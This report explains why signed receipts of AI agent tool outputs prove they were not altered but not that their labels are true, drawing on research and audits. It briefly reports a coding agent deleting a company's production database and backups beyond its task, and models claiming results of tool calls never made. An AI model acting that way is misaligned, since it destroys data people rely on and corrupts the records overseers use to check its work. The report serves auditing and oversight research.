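# Why signed provenance of agent tool outputs does not guarantee they mean what they claim

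## Background: signed records of what an agent's tools returned

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools over several steps. It might search a mailbox, query a database or run a program on a server, and the result of each step affects the next. People seldom watch an agent work, so most of what they know about a run comes from a written record. A growing number of systems sign the record of each tool call so that a later reader can detect tampering.

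A valid signature identifies who signed a record and shows that its contents have not changed since, but it does not show that the contents describe the thing the record names. For example, a validly signed record can name one server but contain a genuine answer about another.

### Agents, harnesses and logs

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it, called the harness, to act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness builds the model's prompts, calls the tools and repeats these steps until the task ends. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that it also controls what the model sees and how the results of its actions come back to it.

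To call a tool, the model writes a request that names the tool and gives its arguments, which are inputs such as a search phrase or the name of a server. The harness runs the tool and adds the data the tool returns, called the tool output, to the text that the model reads next. The model sees only the text that the harness passes along and has no direct access to the mailbox or server that the tool uses.

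The harness that calls the tools usually also writes the log, which records each tool called, its arguments, the time of the call, and what came back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging every step among a harness's ordinary duties, along with dispatching the calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all sixteen.

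Engineers routinely read this log to find the step that failed when a run goes wrong, so they need to be able to trust it. Owners of agents have more at stake. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that someone whose agent moves money or reads health data needs to know what it did, and that the usual logs cannot establish this. A buggy or compromised agent can leave events out of its own traces or invent them, and a company that runs agents for others could rewrite the traces before the owner sees them.

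The model's own summary is even weaker evidence. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) identifies three claims the user has to trust in the sentence "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline": that the agent searched the mailbox, that the search returned three results, and that the emails concern the deadline, which the model may only have guessed from the text. Models sometimes report results from tool calls they never made.

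Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

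### Hashes, authentication codes, signatures and hash chains

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and the slightest change gives a different one, which is why Zhao calls it a fingerprint. Anyone who edits a file can compute a new hash for the edited version, so protecting against deliberate changes also requires a secret.

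A message authentication code (MAC) is a short code that a program computes from data and a secret key. *Message authentication code (MAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a checksum that detects both accidental and intentional changes. The party that makes the code and the party that checks it share the same key, so either could have made it.

In a public-key signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key that anybody can use to check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* (2017), a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Because only the signer holds the private key, the recipient can also prove to an outsider who signed. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls this non-repudiation, which a message authentication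 code (MAC) cannot provide.

A hash chain protects the order of a whole log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, explains that each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing one entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the entire log can still rebuild the chain from the edited entry onward. Periodically giving the latest hash to an outside party defends against this, because a rebuilt chain will no longer match that hash.

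A signed receipt is a record of one tool call by an agent, with a signature or a MAC attached. Figuera's survey describes seven projects that issue or specify such receipts. The projects differ in who holds the key. In one, the platform that runs the agent signs the receipts. In another, the operator sets up a separate program to sign them, and in a third, the server that received the call signs its own responses. The receipt formats also differ in what the signature covers.

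All of this assumes that the underlying mathematics holds. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm, describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, and says they do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards. If an attacker could forge signatures under some older scheme, readers could no longer be sure that receipts signed with it were unaltered. Replacing the scheme would restore that assurance but would not correct a record that was wrong when the harness signed it.

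### Has it been altered, and is it true?

A signed record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was signed. Integrity is easily confused with semantic correctness, which in this report means that the record's content is true of what its label identifies. The label is the part of the record that specifies what the content is about: the subject, the source, the time, the unit, or a filter such as "failed jobs only".

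The signer uses a secret key *k* to compute a code *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the record's bytes *m*, which include both the label and the content, and stores *t* with the record. To check the record, a program computes MAC(*k*, *m*) again and compares the result with *t*. This calculation doesn't depend on what the bytes refer to. If the label was already wrong when the record was signed, the check still passes as long as the record is unchanged. If somebody later corrects the label, the check fails because *t* was computed from the wrong one.

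People who write standards for signed records acknowledge that verifying a record does not show that its contents are true. C2PA is the body behind Content Credentials, a system of signed histories for photographs, video and documents. Its technical working group explains that the credentials establish only whether a history is well-formed, free from tampering and from a signer on a trusted list, not whether it is "true" (C2PA, 2025). *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, the web's standard for digital credentials such as licences and diplomas, likewise states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein" and that recipients have to apply their own rules before relying on a credential (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025).

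In a direct test on agents, Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28. Deliberate falsification is an extreme case, but an honest mistake would be hashed the same way and would also verify.

In Basu's system, the harness issues a MAC-protected receipt for each tool call, and a checking program compares the model's statements with the receipts. On 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of them with a planted error, the program caught 91% of the errors. Responses it rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and Basu attributes most of the remaining 1.3% to tool outputs that were wrong although their receipts were valid. Basu planted errors only in the model's responses, so the benchmark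 hardly tests for wrong tool outputs, and the 1.3% doesn't show how often tools return wrong data in practice. Basu also says that the system isn't meant to catch wrong tool outputs.

A log can also fail by missing an entry. Zhao treats this as a question of completeness, separate from integrity, because signing the entries that exist does not show whether any were never written.

A mislabeled but authentic record has a valid signature but a label that does not fit its content. This can happen without anyone lying or breaking in. The tool may have queried the wrong thing, the right data may have been filed under another name, the data may answer a slightly different question, or somebody may misread a unit or a date. A careful reader is most likely to check the signature, which is valid in all of these cases.

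### A constructed example: last night's backup

In a hypothetical example, a company has two database servers. The production server holds the live data customers use, and the staging server holds a smaller copy where engineers test changes. One morning an engineer asks an agent whether last night's backup of the production database completed.

The agent calls a backup-status tool with the argument "production". The tool looks up this name in a configuration file to find the server's address, but the entry contains the address of the staging server. The tool asks the staging server, which correctly reports that its backup finished and came to 412 GB. The harness records the answer under the name in the request and signs it. The receipt reads "production, complete, 412 GB", every signature verifies, and the agent tells the engineer that the production backup completed.

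It is hard to find a component that malfunctioned. The staging server correctly reported its own status. The model passed on what it received, so a system like Basu's, which compares the model's words with the receipt, would find that they agree. Nobody altered the log. The mistake is in one line of a configuration file that may not appear in the receipt. The engineer wrongly believes they have evidence of whether the production backup completed or failed.

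The engineer could easily have compared the new figure with the previous production backup, which was 1,930 GB. The new one is about 21% of that size, which should raise a doubt because a live database rarely shrinks that much overnight. The drop could still have a harmless cause. Someone may have deleted an old archive, switched on stronger compression, or changed the schedule so that the nightly job saves only what is new. The engineer would have to investigate to find out. The signature makes it very unlikely that somebody edited the number after signing, so the engineer can concentrate on what happened before then.

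Confusion between staging and production has done real damage. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the company's production database and all the backups on the same storage volume with a single call, in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that access tokens with broad permissions had let the agent reach production from staging. A wrong label played no part in the deletion, but a company in that position would badly want to know whether the last receipt marked "production, complete" was about production.

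### Why look at laboratories

Forensic and hospital laboratories had this problem long before agents existed. A sealed tube of blood can arrive with its paperwork in order but another patient's name on it, an error hospital staff call "wrong blood in tube". The seal corresponds to the signature on a tool output and the name to the output's label, and inspecting the seal more closely will not reveal whose blood is in the tube. Laboratories find the error by comparing the result with other information, often an earlier result for the patient named on the tube.

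They have also kept records that give some idea of how often a genuine sample carries the wrong name, and how many such samples a given comparison catches or misses. The receipt projects in Figuera's survey date only from 2024 onward and have no comparable history. One weakness of the analogy is that a person's blood group or DNA stays the same from one sample to the next, whereas the size of a database can change. Comparing a new sample with earlier ones may therefore work less well for backups than for blood.

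## What a signature on a tool output covers

### One receipt, field by field

Suppose a user asks an agent in Basu's system, NabaOS, whether Alice has written about a deadline. The model requests a mailbox search. The harness runs it, stores a signed receipt locally, and gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier. The model never has the signing key, so it can't make a valid receipt for a search that didn't happen.

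The sample receipt for such a search has nine fields:

| Field | What the harness puts in it | Covered by the printed formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a unique code for this receipt | yes |
| Tool name | "email_search" | yes |
| Input hash | a hash of the search's arguments | yes |
| Output hash | a hash of the raw output | yes |
| Result count | 3 | no |
| Facts | sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | no |
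| Timestamp | the time of the call, in milliseconds | yes |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | no |
| Signature | the authentication code | (the result) |

The paper prints this formula for the last field:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | timestamp, secret key)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard MAC built from the hash function SHA-256. The vertical bars mean the harness joins the fields end to end.

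The formula leaves out the result count and the facts, although according to the paper's text, changing the result count invalidates the signature. If the software follows the formula, anyone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 and the signature would still verify. A reader could catch this by checking the raw output against its hash and recounting the emails, but not from the receipt alone. The omission matters because the program that checks the model's answers relies mostly on the result count and the facts.

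Adding them to the formula would be easy. It would protect the count against later edits, but not against a mistake made when the harness filled it in. Each tool has its own adapter, a piece of code that picks the facts out of the raw output, and the harness would sign any errors the adapter made.

Nobody can simply read the arguments back out of the input hash, so the receipt alone shows that the harness called the search tool but not what the tool searched for. The receipt also has no field for the account that the tool opened. If the user has a work mailbox and a personal one, searching the wrong one produces the same tool name and input hash as searching the right one, unless the account is among the arguments.

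### What the checking program compares

NabaOS instructs the model to tag each factual claim in its answer with the kind of support the claim has. The categories come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified sources of knowledge. For a claim taken directly from a tool, the checking program looks up the receipt, verifies its code, and compares the stated count and facts with the recorded ones. For an inference, such as "Alice seems worried", it checks only that the premises are there, such as that the search found emails from Alice. For a claim that something is absent, it checks that the result count is zero, and for a claim from a website, that the agent fetched a page from that site. It flags any claim without support.

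Checking a claim against a signed receipt can miss errors in claims of absence. If the tool searches the wrong mailbox for messages from Alice and finds none, the model will report that Alice hasn't written. The receipt will have a result count of zero, so the program that checks the claim will pass it.

The program is much better at detecting errors that the model makes. It detected 91% of those planted in Basu's benchmark and raised false alarms on 4% of the 600 scenarios without an error. The best alternative, a small classifier trained on features of the response, detected 68% with 10% false alarms. The receipt check added about 12 milliseconds per response.

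The program found 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims of absence, 89.1% of wrong facts, 87.6% of wrong counts, 82.3% of inferences presented as facts and 78.4% of invented sources. These rates average 87.2%, which doesn't quite match the 91% headline figure, even though every type of error had the same number of scenarios.

Basu warns that ratings such as "Fully Verified" can create "a false sense of security", because they mean only that the answer agrees with the receipts. An accurate summary of the wrong mailbox would earn the top rating.

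### From a valid signature to a true statement

Someone who sees "three emails from Alice" beside a valid signature, and concludes that the user has three emails from Alice, has gone through several steps:

1. The signature verifies. This is a calculation that anybody with the right key can repeat.
2. So a holder of the signing key signed these bytes. This requires that nobody has broken the scheme or stolen the key, and that the reader is checking with the right key for that signer.
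3. So the bytes have not changed since. The same conditions apply, and the conclusion extends only to the fields that the signature covers. Where the receipt holds a hash of the output, the reader also needs the output itself.
4. So the tool returned these bytes in answer to this call. This requires that the signer copied the output correctly and, if several calls ran at once, attached it to the right one.
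5. So the bytes are true of the subject on the label. This requires that the tool reached that subject and held correct data about it, that the answer covers what the reader thinks it covers, and that the reader understands its units and dates.

A signature on a tool output is evidence of who signed it and whether it changed afterwards. It can't establish that the tool returned the signed bytes or that their content is true. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for signed records that link coding agents' sessions to the software changes they produced, makes the same distinction.

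A reader checking a signature needs the right key. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), which proposes a receipt format called Acta, forbids readers to rely on a key that arrives inside the receipt unless an independent trusted source confirms it. Otherwise, a forger could include their own key, and the forged signature would verify. Farley calls this "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance.

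### Saying something and being an authority on it

Computer scientists met a version of this gap in the 1980s while designing protocols for computers to prove their identities to one another. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) presents a formal logic for working out what each party in such an exchange is entitled to believe. The logic distinguishes two easily confused statements. "Q said X" means that Q at some time sent a message containing X. "Q has jurisdiction over X" means that Q is an authority on X and should be trusted about it.

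Three of the rules lead from a signed message to a belief in its content:

- If P believes that K is Q's public key, and P sees X signed with the matching private key, then P believes that Q said X.
- If P also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange, then P believes that Q believes X.
- If P believes that Q has jurisdiction over X, and that Q believes X, then P believes X.

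Suppose a harness signs a receipt stating that the user's work mailbox holds three emails from Alice. The public-key signature shows the reader that the harness made this statement, and a timestamp the reader trusts can show that the message is recent. To accept the statement itself, the reader also has to believe that the harness is an authority on what the mailbox contains. The signature can't establish that, so it has to be added as an assumption.

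The assumption is too generous for most harnesses. A harness can record which arguments it sent and which bytes came back, but it may have no record of which mailbox the tool opened. P would do better to accept the narrower statement that "the search tool, called with these arguments, returned these bytes", which remains true even when the tool has logged in to the wrong account.

The logic assumes that parties believe what they say, and it does not cover untrustworthy parties. It is therefore poorly suited to a harness that deliberately falsifies records, but it suits the honest mistakes that cause most mislabeled records.

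NabaOS fits the rules less neatly because it uses a MAC rather than a public-key signature. The corresponding rule for shared keys holds only if P did not send the message. In NabaOS, the same harness creates and checks the MAC. A successful check therefore helps detect receipts invented by the model, but it shows only that the harness issued the receipt, so the receipt isn't a statement from a second party.

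### Putting the meaning inside the signed part

A person has to translate each real message into a logical statement before applying these rules. Burrows and two colleagues explain that the meanings of a message's parts "are not always apparent from the data contained in the messages". The translation is easy to get wrong. Two of the three later admitted that they had been "rather bold" in assigning meanings in their first published analysis, and had suggested removing an encryption step that turned out to be essential.

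*Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, a 1994 paper by Abadi and Needham, gives as its first principle that every message should say what it means: "the interpretation of the message should depend only on its content". If a reader has to infer part of the meaning from context, someone can change what the message appears to mean by moving it to another context.

In a protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1981, Alice sends Bob a secret key for a private conversation. She signs the key and the time, then encrypts the result so that only Bob can open it. Bob can remove the encryption, encrypt the signed part again for Carol, and send it to her. The signed part doesn't name Bob, so Carol sees Alice's valid signature on a recent key and believes that she is talking to Alice. She may then send Bob something meant only for Alice. Nobody has to forge or alter a signature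 for this to work, and the fix is to put Alice's and Bob's names inside the signed part.

Tool receipts depend on context in the same way. In the backup example, a configuration file outside the receipt defines what "production" means. A receipt would depend less on context if its signed part included the address the tool contacted, the account it opened, the filter and time range it applied, and the unit of each number. These details also have to come from the right source. An account name copied from the user's request only repeats the label, but if the harness gets the name of the open account from the mail server, a reader can compare it with the request.

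Abadi and Needham also warn that signing the hash of a message doesn't show that the signer knew the message, since the signer may have received the hash from someone else. This applies to the many receipt formats that store only hashes of inputs and outputs to keep receipts small and private.

### Who signs, and what that signer can know

In NabaOS, the harness signs the receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) instead uses a separate process between the agent and its tools. Its receipts resemble those of NabaOS, with added flags for whether the call ran and whether it succeeded. Its software provides no way to sign the model's prose or untrusted tool text as a statement, and the receipt includes only a hash of the tool's output. Keeping the signing key outside the agent's process makes it harder for a compromised agent to misuse. But the separate process receives the same requests and answers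 as a harness would, so it is no better able to detect a wrong mailbox. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed records of which actions an agent may take, acknowledges that its receipt "cannot independently prove the host's execution order or honesty".

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, found that two of four model providers, Anthropic and Google's Vertex AI, offered signed tool-call requests. The signature lets a verifier confirm which model requested a call and with what arguments. The survey describes this as integrity vouched for by the provider, which falls short of provenance that a third party could verify. The signature also provides no evidence about the tool's output, which doesn't exist yet when the model makes the request.

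In Farley's format, the usual signer is a program that sits between the agent and a tool server and decides whether to allow each call. It can attest to its own decisions, but an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance", so it doesn't show that the tool ran or what it returned. The draft also has an optional field in which the agent groups its steps. Signatures protect this field from tampering "but do not vouch for its semantic accuracy".

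The format allows a receipt to include supporting statements from other parties, such as a fund administrator's confirmation that the agent may use certain data. Farley allows a reader to count such a statement as independent support only if it has its own signature and the reader knows from another source that the signing key belongs to someone the receipt signer doesn't control. Even then, the statement isn't tied to a particular receipt, so the same signed confirmation can appear in many. The reader has to judge whether it concerns the action in question, because a receipt can be misleading even when both signatures are genuine.

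In another draft, *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), the agent and the caller that delegated the task both sign the same ten fields. These include the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the call succeeded by the agent's own criterion. The draft recommends that the caller at least confirm that the record identifies it correctly and matches a task it delegated, for example by recomputing the input hash. It doesn't require the caller to have seen the output.

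xkumakichi is frank about the limits. A caller that signs whatever it receives "adds attribution but no verification". If caller and agent share a process or an operator, their signatures don't amount to two independent observers, and two parties acting together can sign a record of something that never happened. The draft concludes that a second signature "does not establish that the record is true". Honest parties have a problem here as well. If the caller asked for "Alice's emails" and the agent passed on exactly that request, both will compute the same input hash and sign, whichever mailbox the tool then opened.

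In Sello, the protocol Figuera proposes in *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives a call signs a receipt for what it observed. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it and publishes the encrypted version in a public log. A compromised agent or operator can't forge this receipt without the service's key.

This arrangement can also expose some wrong labels, because the receipt identifies the key that signed it and a registry links each key to a named service. If the user's two mailboxes belong to different mail companies, searching the wrong one produces a receipt from the wrong company, and an owner who checks the name will notice. If both mailboxes are with the same company, the key is the same, and the owner would need another field to tell them apart. Sello lets services add their own fields, so a mail company could include the account. If the called service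 is an intermediary that retrieves data from other systems, its signature identifies only the intermediary.

Figuera acknowledges that a service signing receipts could still collude with the agent's operator or sign an old event again as if it were new, and that an agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts. Services also have little reason to take part, and the paper reports that none had adopted Sello as of May 2026.

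A public anchor, at the other extreme, holds almost no information about the call. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that groups events into batches of, for example, 100. It hashes the events, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash *M*ₜ remains for the batch. It then computes *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), where H is the hash function and *R*ₜ₋₁ is the previous batch's value, and publishes the 32-byte result on a blockchain.

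The blockchain can show that this hash existed by a certain time and that everybody sees the same one. It contains no event content, so it can't show whether an event's label was right. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their system cannot guarantee the truth of new entries after an attacker has taken over the machine.

Their recorder has a field for whether each action ran in development, staging or production. In a constructed case of an agent acting on the wrong environment, searching this field found only the relevant event, while a plain text search for "staging" returned that event and an irrelevant one. The field is clearly useful to an investigator, but its value has to come from the environment itself, because a recorder that reads it from a faulty configuration file will anchor the wrong value.

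### What signing achieves

Signing rules out later editing as the cause of a bad record, and a public-key signature also makes it hard for the signer to disown the record. With NabaOS, there is a good chance of detecting a model that passes off an invented search as a real one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how well the different layers of protection detect tampering by altering a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each kind of attack. Plain logging detected nothing. A hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions, missing only the final event, which has no successor to expose the change. Adding the batch hashes caught all ten. Some attacks presented a second, internally consistent version of the history, which only the published anchors exposed, again in all ten cases. There were no false alarms. All of these attacks changed or replaced a record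 after the recorder had written it, so the test did not cover labels that were wrong from the start.

The missed final event illustrates a general weakness of chains. Farley notes that someone can remove receipts from the end of a chain and leave every remaining link and signature valid. Detecting the removal requires a signed count of the expected receipts, kept where the issuer can't rewrite it.

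The protection adds little delay and costs little money. The full flight recorder added a median of about 48 microseconds per event, and anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain network. Figuera's software took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a Sello receipt and about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. These times exclude sending anything to a public log or blockchain, which can happen in the background.

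Signed records also make it safer to compare results, such as the two backup sizes. If someone could have changed the older figure undetected, a match would be weak evidence. A signature on the older record rules out such a change, but the engineer still needs a reason to think its label was right.

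## How a genuine tool output comes to carry the wrong label

The engineer's question about the production backup passes through several programs, usually written by different people. The harness passes the model's request to a wrapper, a small program that translates it into the form a particular service expects. The wrapper calls the service's application programming interface (API), the set of requests the service accepts from other software. The service looks up the answer in its data and returns it by the same route. None of these programs handles the whole route, so the name at one end can stop matching the data at the other without any of them reporting an error.

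### Four kinds of mislabeling

In the backup example, one wrong line in a configuration file led to the receipt "production, complete, 412 GB". Three other mistakes could have produced the same receipt.

| Kind | What goes wrong | How the receipt comes to read "production, complete, 412 GB" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The tool queries something other than what the label names | The configuration file gives the staging server's address for "production" |
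| Wrong label | The right data get another item's name | The tool fetches a list of sizes for all servers, one value is missing, and staging's 412 GB moves up into production's row |
| Wrong scope | The data answer a different question | The tool ignores the date in the request and returns the oldest production backup on file, from when the database was smaller |
| Wrong meaning | Somebody misreads a unit, a field or a date | The size column once held the full size of each backup, but since an upgrade it holds only the data added since the previous one |

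Adding the server's address to the receipt would expose the configuration mistake but not an ignored date or a redefined column, because in those cases the figure comes from the right server. Comparing 412 GB with the previous 1,930 GB gives the engineer reason to doubt the figure in all four cases but doesn't show which mistake to look for.

Hospitals draw a similar line between taking blood from the wrong patient and putting the wrong name on a tube from the right one.

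### From the question to the data

An agent can word a request incorrectly. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, asked an agent to find clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 violations", meaning breaches of a US law on registering trials and publishing their results. The agent searched for the whole phrase instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801", and got an empty list. A receipt for this search would correctly record zero results, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that no trial had broken the law.

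An agent can also act on the wrong system. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent ran into a "credential mismatch" in staging and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held production data. The cloud provider has since restored the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

After the model names a tool, the harness has to find it. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a server offers a list of tools, each with a name and usually a description. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, published in September 2025, points out that the standard had no formal way to tell apart two tools with the same name. In a survey of 1,470 MCP servers, Microsoft found name clashes among 775 tools. A tool called "search"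 appeared on 32 servers, "execute_query" on 11 and "list_tables" on 10.

Suppose an agent connects to one server for the production database and another for staging, and both offer a tool named "execute_query". OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stops with an error, and Claude Code avoids the clash by adding a unique prefix to each name. A harness that keeps only the last tool registered under a name would send every query to the same database, and a receipt that records only the tool's name wouldn't show which database ran the query. Microsoft's survey counted clashes across public registries, so it doesn't show how often a single agent has two clashing tools.

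The model chooses tools by their descriptions because it can't see the code behind them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a checker built on a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 MCP tools. It found mismatches in 1,907 of them, or 9.93%. One tool's description said it gave local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as uploading the user's query to another company, which don't necessarily make the answer wrong. In the rest, about 7.5% of all the tools, the description misstated or obscured what the tool does, most often by including a function that the code lacks. These figures seem roughly right, because the checker was correct on 96.75% of 400 real tools that people had also checked.

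Even a well-made wrapper depends on the API to apply its filters. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes an agent that asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation gets the name of one filter slightly wrong. The API ignores the unknown filter instead of rejecting it, counts every sample that meets the other condition, and returns the total with HTTP 200, the standard success code. Dip and colleagues call this a silent failure, meaning a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. They found at least one in 11 of the 15 public research APIs they tried.

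A filter can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the request. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analyses 22 incidents in a personal assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a component checked three places for a registry file, but the installation process had put it somewhere else, so the component switched to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the log. The automated tests all passed because they were based on the same wrong file layout. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures Wu documented, after between 13 hours and 60 days.

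The data source at the end of the route may itself hold test data. On the evening of 3 July 2017, some financial websites showed Amazon and Microsoft losing more than half their value and priced several companies, including Alphabet and eBay, at exactly $123.47. Corvo (2017), in *Market Data Glitch Shows Tech Companies’ Stock Prices Crashing*, reports that nobody had traded at that price and that Nasdaq was investigating improper use of its test data. In DW's *Nasdaq glitch sees one stock rise 3,000%*, Nasdaq attributes the data to "normal evening test procedures".

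The test data were genuine, and if Nasdaq had signed them, the signature would have verified. People noticed them because unrelated companies rarely have identical share prices. Tests of exchange software often use historical data, according to Corvo, and last month's prices would have been much harder to spot.

### From the data back to the agent

A service that handles many requests at once has to match each answer to the right request. GitHub's February security advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes how the official MCP software for TypeScript could get this wrong. Each client numbered its requests from 0, and the server software kept a table linking each number to the connection waiting for the answer. Some operators shared one copy of the connection software among several clients. If two of those clients sent request 0 at about the same time, the later entry overwrote the earlier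 one, and an answer meant for one client went to the other. The number on the answer matched the receiving client's request, so the answer looked correct. Servers that created a fresh copy for each request avoided the problem, and since version 1.26.0 the software stops with an error if an operator reuses a copy.

ChatGPT had a similar fault in March 2023. OpenAI explained that its servers fetched user information from a cache, a temporary store of frequently used data, over shared connections. Requests and answers on each connection formed two queues. If a server cancelled a request after sending it, the answer stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error because the data had the wrong form, but sometimes the form matched and one user saw another's information.

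The bug may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. One of OpenAI's repairs was to check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. This is a correlation check, which compares a record with other information that should agree with it if the label is right.

Values can also get the wrong label when a program identifies them by position. Another program in Wu's system read a model's output in groups of three lines, and the model occasionally left a line out. When a line is missing, a program like this gives every later line the label meant for the line before it. If all the lines are free text, nothing looks malformed, and one item's description can end up under the next item's title.

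A tool can also return an error as a normal result. MCP has a flag for failed calls, but Microsoft found that many servers return error messages as ordinary text without setting it. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 unflagged results (59%) as describing errors. Many of the services require a login that the automated survey didn't have, so the share is probably lower in normal use. A harness that relies on the flag would sign these calls as successes.

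The model may detect an error when the output reaches it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and planted a fault in one tool call in most of the runs. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agent treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with one item removed, the rate fell to 58.8%. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs without a planted fault, so some of the 58.8% may be unrelated to the wrong value. Telling the agent to check each result made no measurable difference.

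Kraishan tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and the stronger models now available may do better. But Kraishan created the wrong values by altering correct ones, whereas a mislabeled output contains real data from a real system, which probably makes the error harder for a model to detect.

### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues looked for silent failures along the whole route in a September 2026 audit of ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. They define silent failure more broadly than Dip and colleagues do. A call counts if it appears to succeed but the information is incomplete, altered or ambiguous for the task, and nothing adequately warns the agent or the user.

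They randomly sampled 63 biological databases and other resources. For each, an AI agent read the manuals, release notes and bug reports and listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to disagree. Each suspected fault became a concrete query, which another agent ran through ToolUniverse without being told to look for a fault. If the fault appeared, the agent ran four more queries aimed at it. Otherwise it ran two more. An AI evaluator judged the runs. Two authors then reviewed 198 test cases from 15 resources by hand, repeating the calls themselves, and confirmed 91 failures.

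Of the 91 cases, 52 arose at the API, 25 in the wrapper, and 11 in the resource itself or in the agent's interpretation. The authors couldn't place the other three.

One failure involved the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, which holds more than 61,000 records of molecular and cellular structures. A search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000 of them. If 5,000 records match, the agent gets a valid list of 1,000 and no notice that 4,000 are missing. Singh and colleagues cite this as a case where a limit on results turned into a claim of completeness. The unstated label "all matching records" is wrong even if every record on the list is correct.

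Another came from ChIP-Atlas, a collection of experiments that includes data on where proteins attach to DNA. One of these proteins, SMAD3, becomes active when a cell adds phosphate groups to it. ChIP-Atlas files data on this active form, phospho-SMAD3, under plain "SMAD3". The authors think the merger may be intentional, and it may well suit someone browsing for everything about the protein. But a researcher who wants to compare the active and inactive forms can't tell from the label which form the data describe.

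In ChIP-Atlas the agent also misread a score. A program called MACS2 finds places where a protein seems to attach and scores each of them as

*S* = −10 · log₁₀(*q*)

where *q* is the estimated share of false positives among results at least as strong. A score of 500 therefore means *q* = 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent took 500 for a raw count. Anyone who made the same mistake would think a score of 500 was twice as good as 250, although the two values of *q* differ by a factor of 10²⁵. The documentation explains the formula. Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, is less helpful, because it supplied values through its API without the unit, leaving the agent to infer which of two common scales they used.

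The 46% of test cases that failed (91 of 198) is not a general failure rate, because each case was created only after an AI agent had found something suspicious in the documentation. Singh and colleagues warn against treating the proportions as typical. They also describe their choice of the 15 resources in two different ways, once as random and once as based on documented signs of failure.

The split between API and wrapper is rough as well. The main text treats the Data Bank's 1,000-record limit as an API problem, but the appendix lists it under the wrapper. Searching for disagreements between documents is also more likely to find missing fields and filters than mistakes in an agent's reasoning, which may partly explain why so few of the failures began with the agent.

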